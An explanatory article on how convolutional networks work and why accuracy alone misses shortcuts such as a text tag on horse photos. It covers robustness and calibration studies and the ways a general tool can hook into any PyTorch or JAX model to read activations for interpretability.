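# Building one tool that applies several interpretability methods to any convolutional network, so that accuracy is not the only check

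## What is inside a convolutional network that a tool could inspect?

A convolutional neural network turns an image into an output, such as the label "horse" or "car", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure sets the numbers used in those steps, called weights, by adjusting them until the network's outputs mostly match the labels on many example images. People usually judge the network by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly, which depends only on the final output. Interpretability researchers study the steps that produce that output, and they have developed several methods that each give a partial view. A general analysis tool would combine those methods and run them on any convolutional network, whatever its layout.

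Le, Le and Vo found in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) that small convolutional networks are still the standard baseline on mid-range devices that process images locally, such as boards with their own accelerator chip. In *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), Buchner, Osuala and colleagues report that the U-Net, a convolutional design, remains the backbone of most software that outlines organs and tumours on scans. Vision transformers, a newer design that relates every patch of an image to every other, have not replaced such networks in the clinic.

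### From an image to a block of activations

A colour photograph is a grid of numbers with three values at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes a block of numbers like this and computes another from it using a small array of weights called a filter. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products and a constant to get a single number. It then moves the filter and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole image.

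A 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right detects vertical edges that are brighter on the right. The filter multiplies each pixel's brightness by the matching weight and adds the products. Over a patch of even grey, the products cancel and the result is 0. Over a patch with brightness 10 in the left column and 200 in the right, the result is 3×200 − 3×10 = 570. Applied across a grey image, the filter produces a grid of results that shows where such edges lie. A trained network learns its filters from data. Birchfield (2026) notes in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook he produced largely with an AI model, that the first layer often learns edge and blob detectors of this sort whatever the task.

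On a colour image, a filter must also cover the three colour values at each pixel, so a 3×3 filter has 3×3×3 = 27 weights. It still gives one number per position. A layer has many filters, often dozens or hundreds, and stacks their maps into a block with two indices for position and a third for the filter that produced the number. A channel is one such learned detector, applied at every position of the image, and an activation is the number in one cell of the block. The next layer treats this block as the first layer treated the photograph, except that its filters span all the incoming channels. With 64 incoming channels, a 3×3 filter has 3×3×64 = 576 weights. A researcher can draw a first-layer filter as a tiny colour picture but can't draw a filter 64 channels deep that way, which is much of the reason that looking at the weights directly is of limited use.

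A filter uses the same weights at every position, so we can describe what a channel responds to without specifying a location in the image. To test the benefit of this, Birchfield trains two networks to tell a plus sign from a circle in 16×16 images, with all the training shapes near the centre, and then tests them on shapes near the corners. Both networks classify every training image correctly. At the corners, an ordinary network with a separate weight for every pixel falls to 73.3% accuracy, while the convolutional one stays at 100%. Shared filters don't account for the whole difference, since the convolutional network also ends with a step that discards position.

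*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on combining interpretability methods, describes a layer's output as a cube that can be divided in several natural ways. A single cell is one detector at one position. A column holds all the channels at one position, so it describes everything the layer has computed about that part of the image. A flat slice holds one channel at all positions, and laying it over the image shows where that detector responded. A column doesn't separate its detectors, and a slice shows only one detector. Looking at every cell individually loses no information, but there are tens of thousands of them.

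### What happens between the convolutions

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows most convolutions, replacing every negative number with zero and leaving positive numbers unchanged. If the bright side of the edge in the example above were on the left, the filter would give −570 and the ReLU would turn that into 0. Without a ReLU or something like it, a stack of convolutions would amount to one big convolution, so adding layers would add nothing.

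Pooling shrinks the block. Max pooling, the usual kind, keeps only the largest activation in each small window. The window is often 2×2, which halves the height and width. A pattern that shifts slightly within the window still gives the same result. Designers commonly double the number of channels when they halve the grid. Pooling also makes each deeper activation depend on a larger area of the photograph. In the Stanford lecture *What's Going On Inside My Model?*, Katanforoosh says that an activation in the third layer of one well-known early network depends on a patch of about 80×80 pixels in a 256×256 image. Cells deep in a network therefore correspond to large, overlapping regions of the photograph, and any map a tool draws from them will be coarse.

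Batch normalisation keeps the scale of the activations under control during training. For each channel, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both computed over the current batch of training images, then applies a learned scale and offset. After training, the layer normally uses fixed averages of these statistics from training, so that the result for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. A tool has to make sure the network is in this mode before measuring anything.

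A skip connection adds the input of a group of layers to that group's output. If the layers compute F(x), the next layer receives x + F(x), so the group only needs to learn a correction to x. Engineers also call this path a shortcut. This is unrelated to the other use of "shortcut", which means a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is about.

### From the last block to a label

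At the end the network has to turn a block into a verdict. Older designs flatten the block into a long list and feed it through several more layers of weights. Many later ones use global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its mean over all positions. Katanforoosh works through a block of 4×4 positions and six channels, which becomes six numbers. Each class then has its own weight for each channel, and the score of a class is the weighted sum:

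score = w₁ × mean(channel 1) + w₂ × mean(channel 2) + …

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses the fact that the score is a weighted sum of channel averages. Applying the same weights to the channels before averaging gives a map of which positions contributed to the score.

This raw score is the logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With two classes and logits of 5 and 3, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making images that activate chosen parts of a network, treats a logit as the evidence for one class, and a probability as how likely that class is given the evidence for all of them. The difference matters when inspecting a network because the probability of "horse" can rise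 just because the evidence for "car" fell, even if the horse logit stayed the same.

An embedding is the list of activations that represents one image at a chosen layer. Researchers often take it just after global average pooling, which shortens it. In ResNet-18, a widely used network with skip connections, the last block outputs 512 channels at each of 7×7 positions, or 25,088 numbers, and pooling reduces them to 512. An embedding can hold a lot of information. Birchfield took a ResNet-18 already trained on a general collection of photographs and replaced its final layer with one trained to tell cats from trucks, using only 15 images of each. The resulting network classified 98.1% of test images correctly. This somewhat overstates how informative the embedding is, since the original collection already included cats and several types of vehicle.

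Finally, a tool can compute a gradient, which measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes. If the gradient of the horse logit with respect to some activation is 0.5, then raising that activation by a very small amount raises the logit by half as much. A computer obtains the gradients for all the pixels or activations in one backward pass, starting from the output and multiplying the local rates of change layer by layer. Training uses the same procedure to compute how the error changes with the weights, whereas an analysis tool keeps the weights fixed and computes how a logit or an activation changes with the image.

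Repeated multiplication can shrink a gradient to almost nothing. In a 30-layer network that Birchfield built with an older activation function instead of ReLU, the gradient at the first layer was about 2×10⁻¹⁹ times the size of the gradient at the last. Adding skip connections made the two nearly equal, because the "x +" in x + F(x) gives the gradient a route back that bypasses the multiplications.

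A network normally returns only its final output and discards the intermediate results. To read those results, a tool must attach hooks, which are small functions that copy or change the data passing through a given part of the network.

### Three kinds of method

Researchers use feature visualisation to study what one part of the network responds to, rather than to analyse a particular photograph. The part may be a single cell, a channel or a class logit. Researchers can find images that activate it strongly in a dataset, or make one by starting from random noise and using gradients to change the pixels step by step until the activation is high.

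An attribution method explains one output for one image, such as a high horse logit for a photograph, by dividing responsibility for it among the pixels, or among positions or channels in some layer. When the result refers to places in the image, the tool can draw it over the photograph as a heatmap. Some methods use gradients. Others cover part of the image with a grey square and record how the output changes, which requires no access to the network's interior. *Feature Visualization* notes that others have used several names for attribution, including "feature visualization".

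Embedding methods compare many images at once to find which ones the network represents similarly and whether, for example, the cats lie apart from the trucks. Nobody can look at points in 512 dimensions, so researchers usually compute a two-dimensional map that keeps neighbours together as far as possible, then look for groups. This computation doesn't use the class labels, so any separation between classes comes from the embeddings.

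### A toy network for horses and cars

Real networks are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have one that is not. Suppose that a network has two classes, "horse" and "car", and that its last convolutional layer produces a 2×2 grid with three channels, twelve activations in all. Channel A responds to the animal, channel B to a text tag in the corner of the photograph, and channel C to brightness. Global average pooling takes the mean of each channel, and then

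horse logit = 1 × mean(A) + 2 × mean(B) + 0 × mean(C)

while the car logit is always 3. A real network would compute the car logit from the same three means with other weights; fixing it keeps the sums short. The tidy meaning of each channel is a simplification too. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies.

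The first photograph shows a horse with a tag in the corner of the image. Channel A is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, so its mean over the four positions is 1. Channel B is 8 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is 2. The second photograph shows a horse with no tag. Channel A has a mean of 4, as it would if the horse filled the frame and A were 4 at all four positions. Channel B is 0 everywhere. Channel C can take any value in either photograph because its weight is 0.

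| Photograph | mean(A) | mean(B) | Horse logit | Car logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with a tag | 1 | 2 | 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 | 3 |
| Horse without a tag | 4 | 0 | 1×4 + 2×0 = 4 | 3 |

In both cases the horse logit is the higher of the two, and the network labels both photographs correctly.

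## Why is accuracy not enough to check a trained network?

The toy network has 100% accuracy on its two photographs, although in one of them most of the horse logit comes from a text tag. Suppose a larger test has 1,000 photographs, half of horses and half of cars. Nearly all the horse photographs have a tag and nearly all the car photographs have none, so the presence or absence of a tag matches the label in 950 of them. A network that responds only to the tag scores 95%. Another network that ignores the tag and recognises the animal or vehicle, but fails on 50 difficult photographs, also scores 95%.

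Now suppose someone takes 1,000 new photographs and tosses a coin to decide whether each one gets a tag. The tag network's accuracy falls to about 50%. The object network's accuracy stays near 95%, provided the new photographs are no harder than the old ones.

The two networks behave differently on the original test. If their errors are unrelated, they both get only two or three of the same photographs wrong, and they give different labels to about 95 of the 1,000. In all 50 photographs that the tag network gets wrong, the tag doesn't match the label. A person who looked through those photographs might notice this, but accuracy only measures how many errors there were.

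### Why a held-out test set doesn't separate them

Developers usually collect one set of images, split it at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. This catches a network that has only memorised its training images, because memorised answers don't help with new ones. It doesn't catch the tag network, because a random split puts roughly the same proportion of tagged horses into both parts. Collecting 100,000 test photographs from the same source would measure each network's 95% accuracy more precisely, but the networks would still score about the same.

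*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on this standard kind of test but fails when conditions change. The team trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A network could therefore classify the images by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. All three rules also worked on test images from the same source. When the team changed the positions, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned to go by position. The network was not convolutional. Shared filters would have ruled out this particular shortcut, much as they helped in Birchfield's experiment with plus signs and circles, but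 they wouldn't stop a network from counting white pixels.

Real image collections contain shortcuts that nobody put there deliberately. Cows usually stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow". Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognize a cow at the beach and label an empty green landscape as grazing sheep. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and this allowed fairly good predictions because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others. Larger collections don't necessarily help, because a bias in how people take photographs persists however many they take.

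Some researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a copyright tag on horse photographs and snow behind wolves as well-known cases. They attribute the effect partly to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the cue that is easiest to fit when several predict the label. In the example above, using the tag alone removes most of the training error. Only the few images with a misleading tag train the network to use the object, and a large network can memorise those.

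### Texture bias, and how the test affects the answer

A shortcut can also be part of the object. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and another group of colleagues reported that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture, such as fur or skin, while people rely on shape. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use as a standard test. The group made images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and recorded which cue the answer followed. The resulting score, called shape bias, is

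shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) report an average of 0.96 for people. They measured 0.21 for a ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the ResNet-18 described earlier.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the added textures contained colours and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object, so the texture cue took up more of the image. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. A forced choice between conflicting cues also shows only which cue the network favours in that conflict, and the network might still depend heavily on the other cue in ordinary photographs.

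The researchers therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress texture, they smoothed surface detail while keeping edges. To suppress local shape, they cut each image into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt the overall outline, they did the same with a coarser 3×3 grid. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each image for a fifth of a second.

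| Accuracy kept after removing | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |

This evidence suggests that the standard network depends much more on small pieces of outline than on texture. On intact images, the basic ResNet-50 scored 95.4% and the modern one 93.1%, so someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the network that copes far worse with shuffled pieces. The intact scores need some care because the team chose most of the images from those that a ResNet-50 classified confidently. The manipulations are also imperfect, since smoothing leaves some texture and shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces.

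Whether reliance on texture is a fault depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images relied on texture more than networks for everyday photographs did, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training and found that shape bias didn't reliably predict how well a network performed under new conditions. On ordinary ImageNet tests, the networks with more shape bias were less accurate.

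### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks with the same design and the same training images often don't share the same faults, so the data alone can't always explain faults like these. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. The data and the accuracy score then don't determine which of these networks the developer gets.

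To demonstrate this, they trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet in the same way, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights, among other things. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They then tested the networks on damaged copies of the test images. Under heavy pixelation, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The spread was smaller for some other kinds of damage, at 0.8 points for altered contrast and 0.3 for altered brightness. A network's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the damaged images, so picking the best of the 50 on the ordinary test wouldn't have reliably picked a robust one. A larger type of network with 86.2% accuracy showed the same problem, with a spread of 1.9 points under altered contrast and 0.09 on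 the ordinary test.

In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues studied a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The network was trained first on ImageNet and then on retinal photographs taken in the United States and India. They repeated the second stage ten times with different random starting values. They scored each resulting network by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the team held back a fifth type for testing.

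The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Small samples give noisier scores, so part of the reason could be that there were only 287 photographs from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. But the team found that noise alone would produce a difference this large only about 7 times in 1,000 (z = 2.47, p = 0.007).

They also compared the calibration of two of the ten networks. A network is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary sorts predictions into groups by confidence and computes

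calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The two networks had nearly identical calibration curves for the four familiar cameras but clearly different curves for the fifth. A clinic that referred every patient above some fixed probability could therefore refer different people depending on which random seed the developer had used, and the results for the familiar cameras would not have revealed this.

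Good calibration on images from the usual source doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Suppose the tag network gives every answer with 95% confidence. On the original 1,000 photographs, it is right 95% of the time, so its calibration error is 0. When the tags are randomized, it is still 95% confident but only 50% accurate, and the error rises to 0.45.

### Nine qualities in 326 models

A broad survey can show how often accuracy misleads in practice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 publicly available image classifiers, all on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

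| Quality | How the team measured it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of ordinary test images with the correct label |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy after two attacks that use gradients to make tiny, harmful changes to the pixels |
| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on damaged images, for example after JPEG compression or a change of contrast |
| Robustness to new domains | Accuracy on five collections that include sketches, silhouettes and artistic renditions |
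| Calibration error | Gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over two ways of grouping the predictions |
| Class balance | 1 minus the standard deviation across classes, for both accuracy and confidence |
| Object focus | 1 minus the accuracy lost when a background from another class replaces one from the same class |
| Shape bias | Share of shape answers on images with conflicting shape and texture |
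| Size | Number of weights, as a stand-in for computing cost |

The team divided each robustness score by the model's ordinary accuracy, so a corruption robustness of 0.50 means the model keeps half its accuracy on damaged images. Both attacks use the gradient to move every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. One attack does this once, and the other repeats it ten times. The team left explainability out of the survey because a score for it would depend on the explanation method as well as the model.

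Two of their comparisons hold accuracy nearly constant. In one, they matched 46 convolutional networks with 46 transformers of almost the same size, counting some models more than once. In the other, they compared 19 convolutional networks trained the ordinary way with the same 19 designs trained with a recipe called A1, which uses 600 passes through the training images, heavier image manipulation, and other refinements.

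| Quality | Convolutional | Transformer | Ordinary training | A1 recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Robustness to new domains | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Calibration error | 0.0048 | 0.0046 | 0.0044 | 0.0030 |
| Class balance | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
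| Object focus | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Weights (millions) | 40 | 40 | 39 | 39 |

The convolutional networks and transformers have the same average accuracy, but the transformers keep more of it on damaged images and in new domains. Both differences are statistically significant, while the difference in adversarial robustness isn't. Hesse and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because the matched models still differ in ways the researchers couldn't control.

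With A1 training, accuracy rises by one point while the networks appear to lose almost all their ability to handle damaged images, but an independent measurement conflicts with this result. Hesse and colleagues list an A1 ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 0.80 and a corruption robustness of 0.05, which works out at about 4% accuracy on damaged images. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained with A1 and found 50.9% accuracy on damaged images, against 41.1% for the original training, and 40.6% on artistic renditions, against 36.2%. The difference between 4% and 51% on damaged images is too large to be noise.

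The conflict may come from differences in how the two teams prepared the images. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that inconsistent preparation has made published robustness scores hard to compare. The full results of the larger survey may include an example. Two ordinarily trained networks from the same family, RegNet-y-4gf and RegNet-y-32gf, have corruption robustness of 0.02 and 0.60, and size alone is unlikely to explain that gap. Until someone resolves the conflict, the A1 collapse is weak evidence that accuracy hides a loss of robustness. The large gain in adversarial robustness is also doubtful, because with AutoAttack, a tougher standard set of attacks, the A1 networks scored 0.05 and the ordinary ones 0.03.

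The survey also contains good evidence in favour of accuracy, because the more accurate of its 326 models tended to be better in most other ways. The team measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if two qualities put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Accuracy correlates at 0.72 with object focus, 0.62 with corruption robustness, 0.53 with class balance, 0.44 with adversarial robustness, 0.35 with robustness to new domains and 0.26 with shape bias. Its correlation with calibration error is −0.12, so more accurate models have a slight tendency to be better calibrated.

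This is compatible with the results for the 50 ResNet-50s because the survey covers a wide range of accuracy, from 46% to 88%. Over that range, more accurate models usually do better on other measures too. That trend doesn't help a developer choose between two models that are both 81% accurate. Even over the full range, the correlation is only 0.35, so many models are accurate on ordinary photographs but poor on sketches.

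To rank models on everything at once, Hesse and colleagues propose the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy). For each quality they compute how many standard deviations a model lies above or below a typical model, then take a weighted average:

QUBA = sum of [weight × (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation] ÷ sum of weights

They reverse the sign of calibration error and size because lower is better for both. The three kinds of robustness get a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias get 1/2 each, and the remaining four get 1 each. The transformer EVA02-B/14 ranks first with a score of 1.08, the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2-B ranks third with 0.96, and the widely used ResNet-50 ranks 214th with −0.31. The ranking depends on the choice of tests. When the team replaced their two attacks with AutoAttack, five completely different models took the top places, all trained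 specifically to resist attacks.

### Can better tests replace looking inside?

Almost all of this evidence comes from the networks' outputs. D'Amour and Burgert's teams changed the images and recorded the outputs, and the attacks in the survey used the networks' interiors only to compute gradients. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that developers need better tests and have no use for feature visualisations or heatmaps.

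D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of test beyond ordinary accuracy, and each would show that the tag network relies on the tag. A subgroup test scores part of the data separately. On the 50 photographs in which the tag and the label disagree, the tag network scores 0% and the object network about 95%. A shifted test uses data from a different source, such as the photographs with random tags. A contrastive test changes one thing in an image and checks whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. In the toy network, painting out the tag in the first photograph lowers the mean of channel B from 2 to 0. The horse logit drops from 5 to 1, below the car logit of 3, so the label changes to "car". The changed label is direct evidence of the network's behaviour, whereas a heatmap is an interpretation that may be wrong.

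Subgroup and contrastive tests are limited because somebody has to suspect the cue first. A tester has to think of tags before sorting photographs by tag or painting the tags out. D'Amour's team could compare cameras because they had a record of which camera took each picture. Delzer and Bender note that labels for such subgroups are rarely available in practice and often infeasible to add by hand.

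Even with labels, there may be too few informative images. If the tag agreed with the label in 998 of the 1,000 photographs, the subgroup score would rest on the other two. D'Amour and colleagues had a less severe shortage when they trained ten copies of a network for skin conditions and compared accuracy across skin types. They had only 109 images for one type, too few for a reliable result. For another, with 437 images, chance could explain the variation between the copies. The variation looked systematic only for a type with 798 images, and the team called even that result exploratory. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between corrected versions of a network was also unreliable when the validation images included too few of the cases that mattered.

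This criticism applies less to shifted tests. Testing the pneumonia network on scans from new hospitals revealed a problem without anyone having to suspect the metal tokens. But the drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cue, which a developer needs to know to decide what to fix. The test also works only if the new source lacks the shortcut. The network might have scored well on scans from another hospital with the same tokens and a similar rate of pneumonia.

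Inspecting a network's interior can suggest cues that nobody had thought to look for. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of hidden layers and counted the confusions between classes. They drew the result as a graph, with a point for each class and a line for each confusion, and tracked how it changed across layers and during training. The method works on both convolutional networks and transformers. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it led them to conclude that a network was using seasonal colours to tell tree species apart, although the analysis wasn't designed around seasons. A tree photographed in another season could then mislead the network, and they suggest more varied photographs as the remedy. Counting confusions among the final labels might have raised the same suspicion without access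 to the interior, so the example doesn't prove that looking inside was necessary.

Inspection can also miss things. Delzer and Bender tried to replace hand-made subgroup labels with an automatic method that makes heatmaps for many images and groups similar heatmaps. Images in which the network relied on a tag might then form their own cluster. The method worked poorly when the cue was visually complex or when very few images lacked it, and labelling by hand is also hardest in those cases. Still, when Delzer and Bender compared ways of correcting networks that had learned a shortcut, methods that used explanations generally did better than methods that didn't.

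The two approaches are most useful in sequence. A tool that read channel B in the toy network would show that one corner of the photograph supplies 4 of the 5 points in the horse logit. A developer who had never thought about tags would then know to paint out that corner, and the changed label would confirm that the network depends on it.

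## How can one tool reach inside any architecture?

To find out that the toy network relies on the text tag, a tool has to read channel B in the last convolutional layer. The person who wrote the network knows where that layer is, but a general tool has to work on models that other people wrote, where the layer may have any name and the usual methods may not reach some steps. How well the tool works depends partly on what "any architecture" means.

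### What "any architecture" can mean

Taken literally, "any architecture" covers anything that accepts an image and returns scores, including a decision tree or a paid online service. A tool for all of these can use only black-box methods, which work from a model's inputs and outputs. It can test how covering parts of a photograph changes the scores, or search a dataset for the photographs that score highest for "horse". It can group images by their scores but not by their embeddings, because it can't read hidden layers.

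Making an image by gradient steps is also very slow without access to the network's interior. A colour image of 224×224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a tool has to change each one slightly and rerun the model to estimate the gradient, which takes about 150,000 runs per step. With access to the interior, each step takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

Most toolkits therefore aim to support any differentiable model written in one framework, a software library that supplies ready-made layers and computes gradients. PyTorch is the leading framework in research. Others are JAX and TensorFlow, which many people use through the Keras interface. Within a framework, a tool can read a model's hidden layers and compute gradients for them, which makes feature visualisation, attribution and embedding methods possible.

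To make a heatmap from a hidden layer, the layer must also keep a spatial grid, with rows and columns that correspond to places in the image. Convolutional layers keep this grid. If a network flattens the image into a list at the start, a tool can still attribute the network's output to pixels or single units, but it can't draw a heatmap from the deeper layers.

### Four ways to read an activation

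The most direct way to get an intermediate result out of a model is to edit its code so that it returns that result along with the logits. This works for every model and every step, but Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023) point out in *Extracting and visualizing hidden activations and computational graphs of PyTorch models* that it is slow and error-prone when there are many models to edit.

Hooks let a tool read and change a network's internal values without editing the network's code. PyTorch programmers build networks from objects called modules, each usually a layer or a block of layers. PyTorch calls a forward hook whenever its module finishes, and passes it the module's input and output. The hook can copy the output or return a replacement for the rest of the network to use. A pre-hook does the same for the module's input, and a backward hook receives gradients during the backward pass.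 In the toy network, a forward hook on the last convolutional layer could set channel B to zero, which would have the same effect on the horse logit as painting out the tag.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) change activations inside Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, while it continues the words "The truth is the". Setting three activations in one layer to 10 inverts the meaning of the output, for example from "truth" to "lie". This takes six lines of code with ordinary hooks, including one to remove the hook afterwards, and three with their library, NNsight. NNsight wraps every module so that a researcher can refer directly to its input, output or gradient.

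NNsight first records the requested readings and changes as a graph, then carries them out while the model runs. The researcher can send this graph to a remote server that holds a model too large for most laboratories. A change can't depend on an activation that comes later in the network, since that would create a loop.

A static tracer runs the model's code with placeholders instead of real numbers and records each operation and which operations feed into it. This record is called a computational graph. The tool can then use it to build a version of the model that returns the result of any step. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, includes such a tracer. Static tracing doesn't work when the sequence of operations depends on the image, as in a network that repeats a loop until it meets some criterion.

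Taylor and Kriegeskorte's own package, TorchLens, logs the operations during a real run instead. It temporarily wraps every PyTorch function that returns a block of numbers. Each wrapped function records what it did and attaches an identifier to its result. When a later function receives that result, TorchLens uses the identifier to link the two steps. After the run, it restores the original functions. The log covers only the operations run for that input, so it can differ between images if the model contains if–then branches.

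Taylor and Kriegeskorte compare the four approaches as follows.

| Approach | Ease of use | Models | Steps it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the code | Hard | All | All |
| Forward hooks | Medium | Effectively all | Outputs of modules |
| Static tracing (Torchvision) | Medium | Those with a fixed sequence of operations | All |
| Logging every operation (TorchLens) | Easy | All | All |

The table covers only reading activations, but an analysis tool also has to change them to test whether they matter. Hooks can do this. In 2023, TorchLens, the package in the last row, could not, though its developers mentioned this as a possible extension.

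*Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) takes another approach for JAX, where hooks are awkward because they rely on shared state that JAX's functions are designed to avoid. Johnson's library, Penzai, represents a model as a data structure that lists all its layers. To read or change an activation, a researcher inserts a layer where it is needed and gets back a modified copy of the model. Researchers can also make changes that are difficult with hooks, such as replacing part of a network with a linear approximation. Penzai is harder to use in a general tool because somebody must first express the model in its building blocks, and the ready-made models Johnson describes are language models.

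### How a tool can read the wrong numbers

Layer names are the most obvious difficulty. In PyTorch's version of AlexNet, an early and well-known convolutional network, the second convolutional layer is called "features.3" because it is the fourth item in a group named "features" and PyTorch counts from zero. The last group in ResNet-18 is called "layer4". A tool that looks for "features.3" in ResNet-18 won't find it. TorchLens therefore also gives each layer a name based on its type and position. The name "relu_3_6" refers to the third ReLU, which is the sixth layer overall, whatever the programmer called it.

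Hooks can also miss a ReLU. A programmer can write a ReLU as a module or as a plain function call without changing what the network computes. Hooks attach only to modules, so a tool that collects the output after each ReLU gets different results for two equivalent networks. It can sometimes recover the missing output by reading the input to the next module, but not if the next step is also a function call.

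PyTorch's ResNet-18 has several of these problems in a single block. The block adds the skip connection with a plain "+", which doesn't trigger any hook. It also uses one ReLU module twice. A hook on that module runs both times, and a tool that stores results by module name keeps only the second result.

The same ReLU works in place, writing its result over its input to save memory. Suppose a tool has a hook on the step before the ReLU and stores a reference to that step's output without copying the numbers. If the output at one position is −570, as in the earlier example of an edge with its bright side on the left, the ReLU then overwrites it with 0. The tool reports that the step produced 0, and nothing looks wrong because the stored block has the right shape and plausible values. Taylor and Kriegeskorte call this kind of mistake a silent error.

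TorchLens checks for such errors. It starts from the model's final output, which is known to be correct, and runs the last operation again on the saved inputs to see whether the result matches. It then repeats the operation with random numbers in place of those inputs. The result should be different, unless there is a special reason for it to stay the same, such as a multiplication by zero. If both tests pass, TorchLens moves back one step and checks the operations that produced the saved inputs in the same way, continuing until it reaches the image.

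The overwritten ReLU shows why the check has to go all the way back. When TorchLens reruns the ReLU on the saved value of 0, it gets 0, which matches the saved result, so this step misses the error. At the next step back, it reruns the filter on the saved patch of the image and gets −570, which doesn't match the saved 0.

Taylor and Kriegeskorte ran the check on all of Torchvision's image and video models, more than 700 models from timm, another public collection, and some sound and language models, and concluded that the package works robustly. The check can use a lot of memory because it needs every intermediate result. For one 224×224 image, the first convolution in ResNet-18 alone outputs 802,816 numbers, or about 3.2 megabytes. Saving that output for 10,000 images would take 32 gigabytes, while the 512-number embeddings of the same images fit into about 20 megabytes. A practical tool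 would run the full check on a few images and then save only the outputs of the layers it needs.

### Feeding in the right image and choosing a layer

The check confirms that the saved activations came from the run that took place, but it can't detect whether the image was badly prepared. Some networks take pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1, and many require the tool to subtract the average colour of the training images and divide by the standard deviation. A mistake in this preparation affects every method. If a tool hides part of an image by setting input values to 0, the patch is black for a network with a 0 to 1 range and mid-grey for one with a −1 to 1 range, so two heatmaps could differ because of the patch's colour.

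The tool then has to choose a layer. For an embedding, the output of global average pooling is a reasonable default. For a heatmap, the usual choice is the last layer whose output is a grid, because its channels tend to respond to whole objects or large parts. A tool can find this layer by logging one run and selecting the last block whose output has more than one row and column. Taylor and Kriegeskorte describe similar searches, such as finding every pooling layer that follows a ReLU.

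This rule has exceptions. GoogLeNet processes its activations in several parallel branches and then joins the results, so the last convolution to run holds only some of the channels, and the tool has to read the joined block instead. A U-Net shrinks the grid and then enlarges it to outline an organ at full resolution. Its last grid is the output itself, so a researcher might learn more from a coarser layer in the middle. A general tool should therefore let the user override its choice of layer.

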